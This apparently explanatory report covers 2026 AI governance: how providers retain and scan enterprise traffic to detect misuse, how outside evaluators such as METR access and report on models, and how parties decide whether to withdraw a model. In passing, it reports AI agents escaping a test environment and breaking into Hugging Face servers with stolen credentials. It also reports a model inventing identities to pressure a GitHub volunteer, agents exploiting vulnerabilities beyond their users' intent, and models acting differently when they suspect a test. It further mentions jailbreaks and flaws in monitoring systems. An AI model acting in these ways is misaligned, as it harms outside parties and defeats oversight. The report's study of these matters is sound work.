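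Only the developer could see the whole attack, and even the developer would miss any step the attacker ran on a rival company's model or on an open-weight model on a private machine. Storing the data makes the comparison possible, but someone still has to build software that picks out one payroll program among a vast number of innocent requests.

### What remains under zero data retention

Under zero data retention agreements, filters still check each request as it passes, and Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers to enforce its usage policy. On Bedrock before Fable 5, AWS relied entirely on automated checks. It stored no text and did not let employees read any, though it could pass anonymised classifier metrics to developers. If the checks flagged a possible violation, AWS could email the customer to ask what it was doing, and could suspend customers that did not respond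 or would not comply.

Classifier results help somewhat against best-of-N jailbreaking, because hundreds of borderline scores on one account look suspicious even without the text. They help little against the payroll attack, in which every score is probably low. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), says that a system cannot detect behaviour over time without retaining some information over that time. The dispute is therefore about how much text to keep and who should hold it.

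### Thirty days for Covered Models

In June 2026, Anthropic decided to store all usage data from what it calls Covered Models for a month. Anthropic's *Covered Models* defines these as models whose abilities are a substantial step up from earlier generations and that create elevated risk if misused. Anthropic decides which models qualify. It designated Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, their 5.1 versions on August 31 and their 5.2 versions on November 9.

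Prompts and answers are stored for at least 30 days by default, then deleted automatically unless a safety investigation or a legal duty requires keeping them longer. The rule changed nothing for consumers, whose conversations Anthropic already kept, but it affected organisations that had negotiated zero data retention. Those organisations could not avoid it by buying through a cloud provider, because it applies on every platform that offers the model.

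If the bank buys directly from Anthropic, Anthropic holds the records, but its employees cannot read them by default. Automated systems search the records, and if they flag a conversation, one of a small group of approved reviewers may open it. A log records each access, and the reviewers cannot alter it. The bank can confine the retention rule to one workspace, a separately administered part of its account, and keep zero data retention in the others.

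This arrangement would give someone a fair chance of catching the payroll attack if all three accounts were with Anthropic. An attacker who waited five weeks between steps would probably still escape detection, because the text of each step would be deleted before the next one arrived.

### Bedrock's settings

On Bedrock, a customer agrees to storage and review by choosing a retention mode. AWS defines four, from strictest to most permissive:

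- `none`: AWS stores no text and shares none with the developer.
- `default`: the model's own policy applies. AWS may keep text to prevent abuse, but the developer does not receive it.
- `aws_review`: AWS may keep text and have its staff review it, for models whose developers require human review.
- `provider_data_share`: the customer permits AWS to share text with the developer. AWS now labels this mode "legacy" and shares nothing under it.

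A fifth value, `inherit`, means the customer has made no choice at that level. To find the mode that governs a request, AWS checks the project, then the customer's account in that region, then the model's default, and uses the first value that is not `inherit`. It then compares that value with the minimum the model requires, which is `aws_review` for Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2.

Suppose that the bank's account has the mode `none`, its code-review project has `aws_review` and its marketing project has `inherit`. The code-review project can use Fable 5.2. For the marketing project, AWS passes over `inherit`, finds `none` on the account and makes the model unavailable. Depending on which of Bedrock's two interfaces the marketing team uses, it sees Fable 5.2 listed as unavailable or gets an error when it sends a request. (Only one of the interfaces has projects at all; on the other, the account's mode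 decides.)

The marketing team can still use Opus 4.8, which permits `none`. AWS also stores nothing from Opus 4.8 in the code-review project, even though the bank has allowed review there, because the bank's setting is only an upper limit and AWS does only what the model requires.

A project's setting overrides that of the account that contains it, so the project can be laxer. A bank that wants a firm ban on storage therefore needs an organisation-wide policy that stops its staff from choosing any mode except `none`. AWS supplies a template for one. The policy will also prevent every team from using Fable 5.2, though the bank may not have considered that model when it adopted the policy. If the bank lets AWS route requests to other regions, AWS stores the text in the region that processed it, which can be a problem if the bank has to keep its data in one country.

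### When AWS took over the review

At the June launch, InfoQ reported a requirement to share Bedrock traffic with Anthropic. The requirement was gone by November, and AWS's documentation includes neither a date nor a reason for the change.

The best clue to the date is an earlier version of Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, which already describes text retained through Bedrock as staying in AWS. That version mentions Fable 5 but not Fable 5.1, so it probably dates from before August 31. Anthropic also wrote in it that the policy "goes into effect" on June 9, which might suggest that Bedrock text was never going to leave AWS. That would contradict InfoQ's report and make the name `provider_data_share` hard to explain. But companies often revise such pages without correcting every tense, and text can also stay on AWS's machines while a developer's staff read it there.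 The change most likely came between June and the end of August. It is unclear how much Bedrock text, if any, Anthropic received before then.

Customers' objections are the most likely reason for the change on Bedrock. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that a company that adds another "trusted data vendor" must notify all of its own customers and update contracts. A bank that uses Bedrock has already done this work for AWS, and review by AWS spares it from repeating the work for Anthropic. Anthropic has not given this as the reason for the change.

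Anthropic says that text retained through Google Cloud also stays in Google's environment. It does not say this about Microsoft Foundry, where a customer with zero data retention has to create a separate Azure subscription to use a Covered Model. On AWS, who handles the retained text depends on the service. Anthropic handles it for Claude Platform on AWS, which is distinct from Bedrock, just as it does for direct customers.

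When the records are split between clouds, neither provider has a full record of the payroll attack. AWS could connect the bank's request with the consultancy's if its reviewers looked for such links, but Google would have the record of the script for copying the database.

### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) in early September 2026, together with Fable 5.1. Under EFS, the customer stores the text, and software run by Anthropic or a cloud provider searches it.

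With every option switched on, the bank would set up storage in its own cloud account, encrypt it with its own keys and decide who may read it. Its prompts and answers would go there, and according to Pogorelec, neither Anthropic nor the cloud provider keeps a copy after the transfer. Automated systems search the most recent traffic for patterns that suggest a serious threat, such as work on cyberattacks or biological weapons, or the use of stolen credentials. When they find one, they create a "Safety Case", a report that contains no prompts or answers. The bank's security team collects the report, looks up the conversations in its own records and decides what to do. It might cancel a key, question an employee or dismiss the alert as a mistake.

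The bank's keys prevent any employee of Anthropic or the cloud provider from opening the conversations, but they cannot block the detection software, which has to read the text to search it.

Who runs the software depends on how the bank buys the model. In a statement for the announcement, Wells Fargo describes an arrangement in which "we keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection". Pogorelec reports that on Bedrock and Google Cloud, the cloud provider operates the safeguards and all the data stays in that provider's environment. So a bank on Bedrock relies on AWS to run the detection competently, and Anthropic may learn little about how well it works.

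Customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review are separate options, so a customer that has adopted EFS may still be subject to human review by someone else. Anthropic charges nothing for the system, but the bank pays its cloud provider to store, read, write and move the data. The bank also has to employ people who can judge the alerts, which may well cost more than the cloud services.

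Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) reached its first customers only in late November. Europa Press' *Anthropic despliega Enterprise Frontier Safeguards para que las empresas guarden sus datos* (2026) reported the release on November 24, and Pogorelec called it a public beta the next day. By then, eligible organisations could use EFS on Anthropic's own platform, Claude Platform on AWS, Bedrock and Google Cloud. Foundry, which Anthropic had included in the September announcement, was still "coming soon".

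As an interim measure, Anthropic let eligible customers use the Fable models with zero data retention for their own internal business applications. For up to three months, some customers ran these models without the monitoring across requests that Anthropic had called necessary in June. The real-time classifiers still applied, and Anthropic could withdraw the exemption. The exemption makes sense if the eligible customers are well-known firms that are unlikely to attack anyone, but an attacker could still use a key stolen from one of them. Anthropic itself says that theft of enterprise customers' credentials is difficult to detect without monitoring traffic.

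### Private Safety Processing

OpenAI had previewed a similar system on August 19, about two weeks before Anthropic's announcement. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) presented the two companies as taking opposite approaches. That was true at the time for customers exempt from data retention, because Anthropic had removed the exemption for its best models while OpenAI was looking for a way to preserve it. The companies' ordinary terms were more alike, since OpenAI also keeps logs of business customers' requests for up to 30 days by default.

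OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, in which the text stays in storage that the customer controls while OpenAI's automated systems look for patterns across related requests. The customer receives the full alert. OpenAI receives the alert's category and severity but none of the text, and can use this to decide whether to enforce its rules. To appeal, a customer can choose to show OpenAI the conversations. The one legal exception is that, even under zero data retention, OpenAI keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, for manual review and reporting.

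OpenAI planned to start the rollout in September and publish a technical white paper with it. Its developer documentation now lists zero data retention with Private Safety Processing among the controls for approved customers, and refers to a setup guide and the white paper. The system has therefore moved beyond the preview, but OpenAI does not say how many customers use it.

According to the documentation, OpenAI can also impose two stricter arrangements on a particular customer for particular models after written notice. Under Private Retention, OpenAI stores the text in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure, and no person reads it unless the law requires it. Safety Retention, which is for investigating or preventing "severe risk activity", allows OpenAI to store conversations flagged by its classifiers and have people read them.

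| Arrangement | Who holds the text | Who searches it | Who receives the alert | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30-day rule, bought directly from Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic's software, then approved staff if it flags something | Anthropic | In force since June 9 |
| `aws_review` on Bedrock | AWS | AWS, including its staff | AWS | In force |
| EFS | The customer | Anthropic's software, or the cloud provider's on Bedrock and Google Cloud | The customer | Public beta; not yet on Foundry |
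| Zero data retention with Private Safety Processing | The customer | OpenAI's software | The customer in full; OpenAI gets category and severity | Available to approved customers |

### Why regulated firms want to read their own alerts

Anthropic says that many of its customers work under rules about who may see particular material, such as privileged legal documents, non-public financial information and drug-safety reports. These customers' own reviewers already have the training and clearance to read it. An outside reviewer might break one of these rules just by reading a flagged conversation, even if the reviewer was honest and the access was well logged.

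Large American banks were directly involved in the design. Scott DePasquale heads the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, whose members include the security chiefs of Goldman Sachs and Citi. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, DePasquale said that eight of its members helped define who holds the data and the keys, what automated review can see, and when, if ever, a person may look. Anthropic says it consulted more than 100 customers. The endorsements in its announcement come from firms that wanted the change, so they are good evidence of what regulated customers will accept, but not that the detection works.

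Customers also have a security reason to object to central storage of their usage data. A store holding a month of confidential code and documents from many companies would be very valuable to thieves, and a customer such as a bank cannot inspect the defences of a store it does not own. If the text stays in the bank's own account, a breach of that account exposes only the bank's data.

Apeksha Kaushik, an analyst at Gartner, told CBINEWS that such designs may help firms comply with privacy laws such as the EU's GDPR, but that this depends on how they are implemented and on regulators' guidance.

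The main argument for central review is that a reviewer who has seen many attacks can recognise the start of another, and can tell a real one from an odd-looking but innocent project. OpenAI points out that wider context helps with both. A bank's security team may see one serious alert a year and have nothing to compare it with. But the team knows things that no outsider does, for example that the programmer whose key sent the requests was on holiday.

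### When only the customer gets the alert

How much safety is lost depends on who is misusing the model. If a thief has stolen the bank's key, sending the alert to the bank works well, because the bank is a victim and can cancel the key within minutes. Alerting the bank works similarly well against a dishonest employee, unless that employee is on the team that reads the alerts. Banks have long monitored their staff for dishonesty.

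The bank's alert does not help the other victims. In the payroll attack, the bank might cancel its key and close the case without knowing that the consultancy and the retailer's account were part of the same operation. Anthropic's announcement of EFS does not mention a duty to pass alerts on or explain whether the detection software compares traffic between customers. If the software did so on Bedrock, it could link the bank to the consultancy, but it could not access the retailer's text on Google Cloud.

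The customer may also be the attacker. Under the arrangement Anthropic describes, an alert about the consultancy's account would go to the consultancy. The alert would not stop the attack, and the attacker would learn from it which behaviour to avoid next time. Anthropic has some protection against this because it offers EFS only to eligible organisations, and a new consultancy with no history would probably not qualify. Anthropic's filters would also still check each request. Anthropic has reserved the right to withdraw the interim exemption from storage in response to misuse, but it would first have to learn of the misuse.

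Real cases will often be less clear-cut than that of a front company. A software firm that builds a product on Claude may have a paying client who misuses it. Anthropic already allows some products to extend zero data retention to their own eligible business customers, and is working to support such products under EFS. If the alert goes to the software firm, the firm decides what to do, and it has a financial reason to believe its client's explanation because it would lose revenue by acting against the client.

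OpenAI's arrangement handles the dishonest customer better. A severe alert about the consultancy would also reach OpenAI, which could restrict the account without reading any of its text, or move it to Safety Retention and read what the classifiers flag. An honest bank loses little, since OpenAI learns only that an alert of a certain type occurred. But the alert's category and severity would not reveal that several accounts were asking about the same payroll program. Detecting that would require the automated systems to compare different customers' text, and the phrase "related interactions" in OpenAI's preview leaves unclear whether they do.

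The developer may also miss faults in its own model. Pogorelec notes that EFS can catch AI agents that exceed their users' intentions, for instance by exploiting a vulnerability to get into an internal database. If this happened once at each of 40 companies, each security team would deal with its own incident, perhaps by tightening the agent's permissions, and regard it as a local problem. Only Anthropic could retrain the model, and it would have no reason to do so unless enough of the companies reported their incidents. Gogia observes that zero data retention moves the burden of investigation without removing it, and in this case the burden moves to companies that cannot fix the model.

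## What outside evaluators can see and say

Before adopting Fable 5.2, the bank's security team could read about other people's tests of the model but repeat few of them. It could not switch off the model's filters, read its training records or question the people who built it. Outside evaluators can sometimes do these things, but largely on the developer's terms, which limit what they can conclude and what they can tell a customer.

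### What an evaluator needs

The copy of a model that evaluators test may not be the copy that customers get. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, that outside assessors of its o3 model received early checkpoints (copies saved partway through training) as well as the final launch candidates. A dangerous ability in an early checkpoint is a good reason to worry about the finished model, but a refusal is less informative because later training can change it. In the public contest before Fable 5's launch, contestants attacked a different model, Opus 4.8.

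What a test measures also depends on whether the safeguards are on. Testing without them shows what the model can do, which is what matters if someone steals the weights or finds a universal jailbreak, while testing with them shows what an ordinary user can get. A low hacking score for Fable 5 could mean that the model lacks the skill or that a classifier blocked the requests, and an evaluator would have to test Mythos 5, which has the same weights, to tell.

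When testers have little time, a reassuring result is less reliable than an alarming one, because any jailbreak they find is real but they may have missed others. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reports that METR had less time to test o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, than it had for earlier models. METR expected that more work on drawing out the models' abilities would have produced higher scores, so its published scores are best read as a minimum. OpenAI denied compromising on safety.

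Internal documents let an evaluator check the developer's reasoning as well as the model. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. Part of its evidence was a survey about how people used the model. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and found that the survey was too small, its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model, and wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. Reporting only that METR agreed would be accurate but would leave out most of what it found.

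Outside evaluators receive more material for some reviews than for others. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), an earlier review drew on five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version of its report, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study in those months for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. An evaluator who sees only the answers cannot tell whether a model declined a task because it judged the task harmful or because it suspected a test.

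### From a private finding to a public sentence

An evaluator may report privately to the developer, publish its own report, or supply a passage for the developer's system card, the document released at launch that describes a model's tests. Customers rarely see the private reports. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it includes outside findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", which leaves the choice to OpenAI. UK AISI wrote its own summary for the Fable 5 card, so readers could learn on launch day about its partial jailbreak of the model. The public saw CAISI's opinion of the same model's safeguards only in Anthropic's paraphrase.

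Anthropic's August 2026 report on research risks had a public version and a private one. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic said in the public version that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

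The public sentence was not false, but a reader would probably have imagined a number well below 1.97. Only someone who had seen both versions could point this out. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, and also thought that those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

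### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR did that review as part of a longer investigation into how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. The speedup affects customers indirectly, since faster development leaves everyone less time to test each model. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people and worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. It held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI.

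METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's version of a combined benchmark index, the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Including other developers' models brought the figure down to 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

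Readers can examine the benchmark trend but little of the evidence that persuaded METR. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists the missing items, which include key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk and say that the redactions mattered.

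Narrowing an evaluation's scope can also keep information from the public. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. Unlike a redaction, this kept the answer from METR as well as the public.

### Who may publish, and who may stop a release

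Six METR employees now have access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions within categories defined in advance, and it decides whether a passage falls into one of them. OpenAI announced its own arrangement in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* in November 2026. It covers METR and three other organisations: Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in models; Transluce, a nonprofit research lab; and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models.

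| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four embedded assessors | CAISI and UK AISI, before a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | The company's risks and practices, including internal data and staff interviews | Agreed separately with each assessor | Dangerous abilities and safeguards of models that the developer supplies |
| Redaction | Anthropic may redact within set categories, which it interprets | OpenAI may redact confidential information | Unclear |
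| Publication | METR publishes; Anthropic has no veto | The assessors publish; OpenAI may ask for a delay | For Fable 5, UK AISI's summary and a paraphrase of CAISI's view, both published by Anthropic |
| Who pays | METR took no payment for its autumn assessment; Anthropic supplied free use of its models | Unclear | Taxpayers |
| Power to stop a release | None | None announced | None of their own, though CAISI's parent department restricted Fable 5 |

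Anthropic compares METR's staff to the bank examiners who work inside the institutions they supervise. The comparison fits their access better than their authority. A bank examiner reports to a regulator that can order the bank to change its conduct, while METR can only try to persuade the company, publish its findings or leave.

SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too close to the company and has too few staff, and because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Bot Mutiny adds that a member of METR's autumn team received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also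 acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

Gyges is right that METR could not stop Anthropic from releasing a model. But METR does not seem to simply endorse what it is shown. It publicly called Anthropic's February evidence inadequate and described the missing evidence in November. A customer such as the bank learned things from those reviews that Anthropic had not told it. It is harder to know what METR would do if it found something that could seriously damage Anthropic, because in its published reviews so far it has mostly agreed that the risk was low.

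Payment is another possible source of bias. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to provide embedded evaluators, but said when it announced the arrangement that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic also concedes there that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. It aims to propose by December 15 how governments could support them. METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest by taking no fee, but it still depends on developers for access.

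### Reasons for holding back

Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. For instance, a detailed description of a working jailbreak would also teach readers how to carry it out. Showing such material to a few trusted outsiders and letting them publish their conclusions is a reasonable compromise if they can keep the material safe.

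METR (2026) reported two security incidents. In March, thieves stole a key for using public models and ran up substantial charges. In May, attackers searched METR's systems for weaknesses and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection that METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive in either incident, but it called both near-misses and increased its spending on security. These incidents give developers a fair reason to be careful about what information leaves their offices, but a weaker reason to limit what evaluators can see there. METR's team at Anthropic, for example, works in the company's offices on its equipment.

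Trade secrets are harder to deal with. Anthropic told METR that the November redactions were meant to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". This is partly a safety argument, since a company worried about the speed of AI development has reason not to help its rivals go faster. But a company that only wanted to protect its lead would say the same thing, and outsiders cannot tell the two motives apart without seeing the redacted text.

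In October 2025, METR (2025) judged the redactions in an earlier Anthropic report to be justified on balance. A year later, according to Bot Mutiny, METR wrote that the public had to rely on METR's judgement more than would be ideal. The change doesn't prove that Anthropic had become more secretive, because the earlier report was about whether a model might sabotage its users and the later one was about the speed of research. Evidence about the speed of research is probably more useful to competitors.

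The November redactions also apply to legislators. Liam Byrne, who chairs a business committee in the British House of Commons, wrote to Anthropic about them on November 27. White (2026), who heads the company's British and Irish operations, replied a week later and declined to give the committee the full report or the missing information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing. Anthropic broadly agrees with METR's conclusions, so the cuts probably don't conceal a dispute between them, but only METR and Anthropic can vouch for those conclusions.

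Accountants can audit a company's books confidentially because they largely agree on how to do it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that no such agreement exists for the risk of losing control of AI, since companies do not make standardised claims about it that an auditor could check, and there are no settled methods of measuring it. Cotra therefore wants the evidence itself published, so that the field can develop standards. The November assessment supports this argument. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both unsure how to put it together. Other experts might have read it differently, and publishing such evidence after a delay would let them check METR's reading while protecting much of its commercial value.

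Developers may also worry about legal exposure, although this is an inference from their position and not one of Anthropic's stated reasons. Showing customers' conversations to an outsider might break a developer's promises to those customers, which is a good reason to remove customers' text from what evaluators see. An evaluator's written warning could also help a court later establish that the company knew of a danger. That worry gives developers a reason to avoid learning about faults, but on Thompson's account of responsibility, negligent ignorance is not an excuse.

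### The dismissals at OpenAI

Written agreements specify what an evaluator may publish, but much of what it learns comes from conversations with staff. In early October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. One of them had been METR's main technical contact.

In July, OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Korbak handled the technical contact with METR, and Balesni also worked on OpenAI's investigation.

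OpenAI says the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. Chan (2026) in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* quotes its statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations. It did not describe the violations or connect them with METR, according to Forlini (2026) in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

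Korbak says that OpenAI told him, orally but not in writing, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, his joint letter with Wang and Balesni, says that OpenAI was still writing its policies for the investigation while the work was going on, and that Korbak tried to follow them as they stood. Balesni had been talking to people outside the company about joint commitments to keep models' reasoning readable. The letter says that he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them and kept his managers informed.

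Wang's case seems different. She says OpenAI told her it dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. According to the letter, she had received that access for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove it, and reported the mistake within minutes of opening a sensitive message. The dispute over the dismissals is therefore only partly about what staff may tell an evaluator.

Both sides could be telling the truth about Korbak. Talking to METR may have been part of his job, and he may still have shared something that OpenAI wanted to keep confidential. Without a description of what he shared, nobody outside can judge whether the dismissal was fair. But employees can become more cautious without knowing who was right. If they cannot tell which answers are allowed, it is safest for them to say little when an evaluator interviews them, and METR's autumn work at Anthropic relied on about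 15 such interviews. The three researchers asked OpenAI to clarify how staff may work with outside safety organisations. Doing so would help evaluators whatever the truth about the dismissals.

They also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to end or narrow its work with METR. METR was among the four assessors OpenAI named in November, so the work did not end, but it is less clear whether OpenAI narrowed it. According to the letter, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly promised evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" in September, while the November agreements set a scope for each assessor.

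### The tested model and the system in use

Even an evaluator with unlimited access to the developer would have tested only Fable 5.2, not the review tool the bank built around it. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, told a conference in October that evaluators who test only the model may miss the effect of the harness, the software an agent runs inside. A better harness can even let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. Solaiman added that testing complete agents remains expensive and that the methods are still developing.

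A harness can also let a model act on a bad answer. If the bank lets its tool merge code without human approval, a mistake that an employee might have caught goes straight into the payment system. This change would make the risk to the bank much greater, but it wouldn't affect the model's score on a developer's benchmark.

Safeguards also change after a test. After Fable 5 returned with its new classifier, anyone relying on the June system card would have underestimated how often the model blocked the technique in Amazon's report and how often it interrupted legitimate debugging. A test result needs to specify the filters as well as the date and the model.

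Models may also recognise that they are in a test. PulseAugur's *METR finds Anthropic's Claude Opus sabotage risk low but urges deeper analysis* summarises METR's concern that this awareness could weaken assessments of Claude Opus models' behaviour. Suppose a model refuses to sabotage code in a test because the company in the scenario has an implausible name. Repeating the test would only make evaluators more confident in the wrong answer, because each run contains the same clue. Reading the chain of thought helps if the model writes down its suspicion, but Korbak and colleagues warn that the reasoning of frontier models is becoming harder to monitor, so this may not help for long.

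In some cases, outsiders have now audited a whole system instead of a model. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, spent three weeks inside OpenAI examining the system that monitors the company's internal agents, and found vulnerabilities in it. Testing the model alone would not have revealed them. The findings describe the system as it was on or before July 21. OpenAI says it has since patched the vulnerabilities that affected its production systems, but METR has not verified this.

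Harm can also reach people who never chose to use the model. In the July incident, Hugging Face owned servers that held something the agents were trying to get, but it was not OpenAI's customer. According to Anthropic, during a UK AISI test Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure a real volunteer on the code-sharing site GitHub into approving malicious code. UK AISI says its investigations have found no evidence of real-world harm. A score for completing the task would not have counted the effect on this volunteer. To count such effects, an evaluator has to track what an agent does to outside accounts and people, and contain the test so that the agent can reach only simulated people.

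METR said in its comments on o3 that testing a model's abilities before release is not enough to manage risk. The most useful addition for the bank would be a test of the finished tool, with its real instructions and permissions, repeated whenever the bank changes the tool or Anthropic changes the filters. The evaluators in the table work with developers and have no access to the bank's tool, so the bank would have to run that test itself or hire someone to do it.

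## Why the same finding leads to different verdicts

Even if Anthropic, the US government and the bank all read the same test of Fable 5, they could disagree about whether the model should stay available. Each has also seen other evidence, so they may disagree about how dangerous the model is. Or they may agree about the danger but differ over how much they will accept. Anthropic and the government seem to have disagreed about both the danger and how much to accept in June 2026.

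### How likely must the danger be?

A simple rule from decision theory separates the two kinds of disagreement. Let p be the probability a party assigns to leaving the model up being seriously dangerous. If the party withdraws a model that was not dangerous, it loses W, which for a developer might be sales and customers' trust. If it leaves a dangerous model up, it loses H. Under the rule, the party loses nothing if it withdraws a dangerous model or leaves a safe one up.

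Withdrawing the model then has an expected loss of (1 − p) × W, and leaving it up has an expected loss of p × H. The party should withdraw when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × W, which rearranges to:

**p > W / (W + H)**

The right-hand side is the party's threshold. Each party counts losses in its own units, so only the ratio of W to H matters. The figures below are invented.

| Party | W (needless withdrawal) | H (dangerous model left up) | Threshold | Verdict at 6% | Verdict at 43% |
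|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 100 | 400 | 20% | Keep | Withdraw |
| Government | 10 | 990 | 1% | Withdraw | Withdraw |
| Customer | 50 | 50 | 50% | Keep | Keep |

The government loses little when a private company's product goes offline, but voters would blame it for an attack. The customer loses a useful tool if the model is taken offline, but bears only a small part of any wider harm if it stays available.

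Suppose the developer's tests went well, so it starts with a 2% probability that the danger is real, while the government starts at 20% because it has intelligence about who wants the model. Then a report arrives that is three times as likely to appear if the danger is real as if it is not. By Bayes' rule, each party multiplies its odds by three. The developer's odds go from 2:98 to 6:98, or about 6%, and the government's go from 20:80 to 60:80, or about 43%, so the developer keeps the model up and the government wants it withdrawn.

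### What sharing evidence can settle

If the developer and the government exchange everything they know and the government accepts the developer's 6%, it will still want the model withdrawn, because its threshold is 1%. If the developer accepts 43% instead, it will withdraw the model, though a customer who also believed 43% would rather keep it. The developer and the government will disagree about withdrawal whenever they agree on a probability between 1% and 20%.

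The report didn't change this government's verdict because 20% was already above its threshold. If the NSA was pushing for export controls before Fable 5 came out, some officials may have been in a similar position, and rebutting Amazon's report would not have been enough to persuade them.

Strong enough evidence can still lead both parties to the same verdict. Suppose both put the probability of a real danger at 6% and run a test that would detect one nine times in ten and never gives a false alarm. A clean result would lower the probability to about 0.6%, which is below even the government's threshold. But few tests of safeguards are that reliable.

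Often the parties cannot pool their evidence. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) describe how some bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, use confidentiality agreements that indefinitely bar researchers from telling governments or other developers what they found. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a universal jailbreak and included evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on making a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

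The invented figures also leave out some people's losses. If the government added 100 points for the defenders who would lose a tool for finding flaws, its W would rise to 110 and its threshold to 10%, so at 6% it would leave the model up. The security specialists who signed the June open letter wanted officials to consider roughly this kind of loss.

Parties can also take smaller steps than withdrawing a model. If a tighter filter would remove the danger, and the developer would lose only 10 points by installing it unnecessarily, the developer should install it whenever the probability that it is needed exceeds about 2.4%. At 6%, the developer would fix the bypass and keep the model up. Anthropic could call Amazon's finding minor and still train a classifier against it without contradicting itself, though it also needed the government to lift the order.

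### Absolute and marginal risk

A model's absolute risk is all the harm people could do with it, while its marginal risk is only what it adds to the harm they could already do with other tools. Anthropic relied on marginal risk in June when it showed that weaker models could do the tasks in Amazon's report.

Counting marginal rather than absolute risk lowers H, because it includes only the harm that withdrawing the model would prevent and excludes what attackers could do by other means. If other tools already allow 90% of the harm, the government's H in the example falls from 990 to 99, and its threshold rises from 1% to about 9%. At a shared probability of 6%, it would then agree with the developer. The two could therefore agree on p and still reach opposite verdicts because one counts marginal risk and the other absolute risk.

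Marginal risk depends on what counts as already available. The choice of this baseline "remains an open question", according to *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A developer could compare its model with the tools people had before modern AI, with rival models whose safeguards are working, or with jailbroken rival models.

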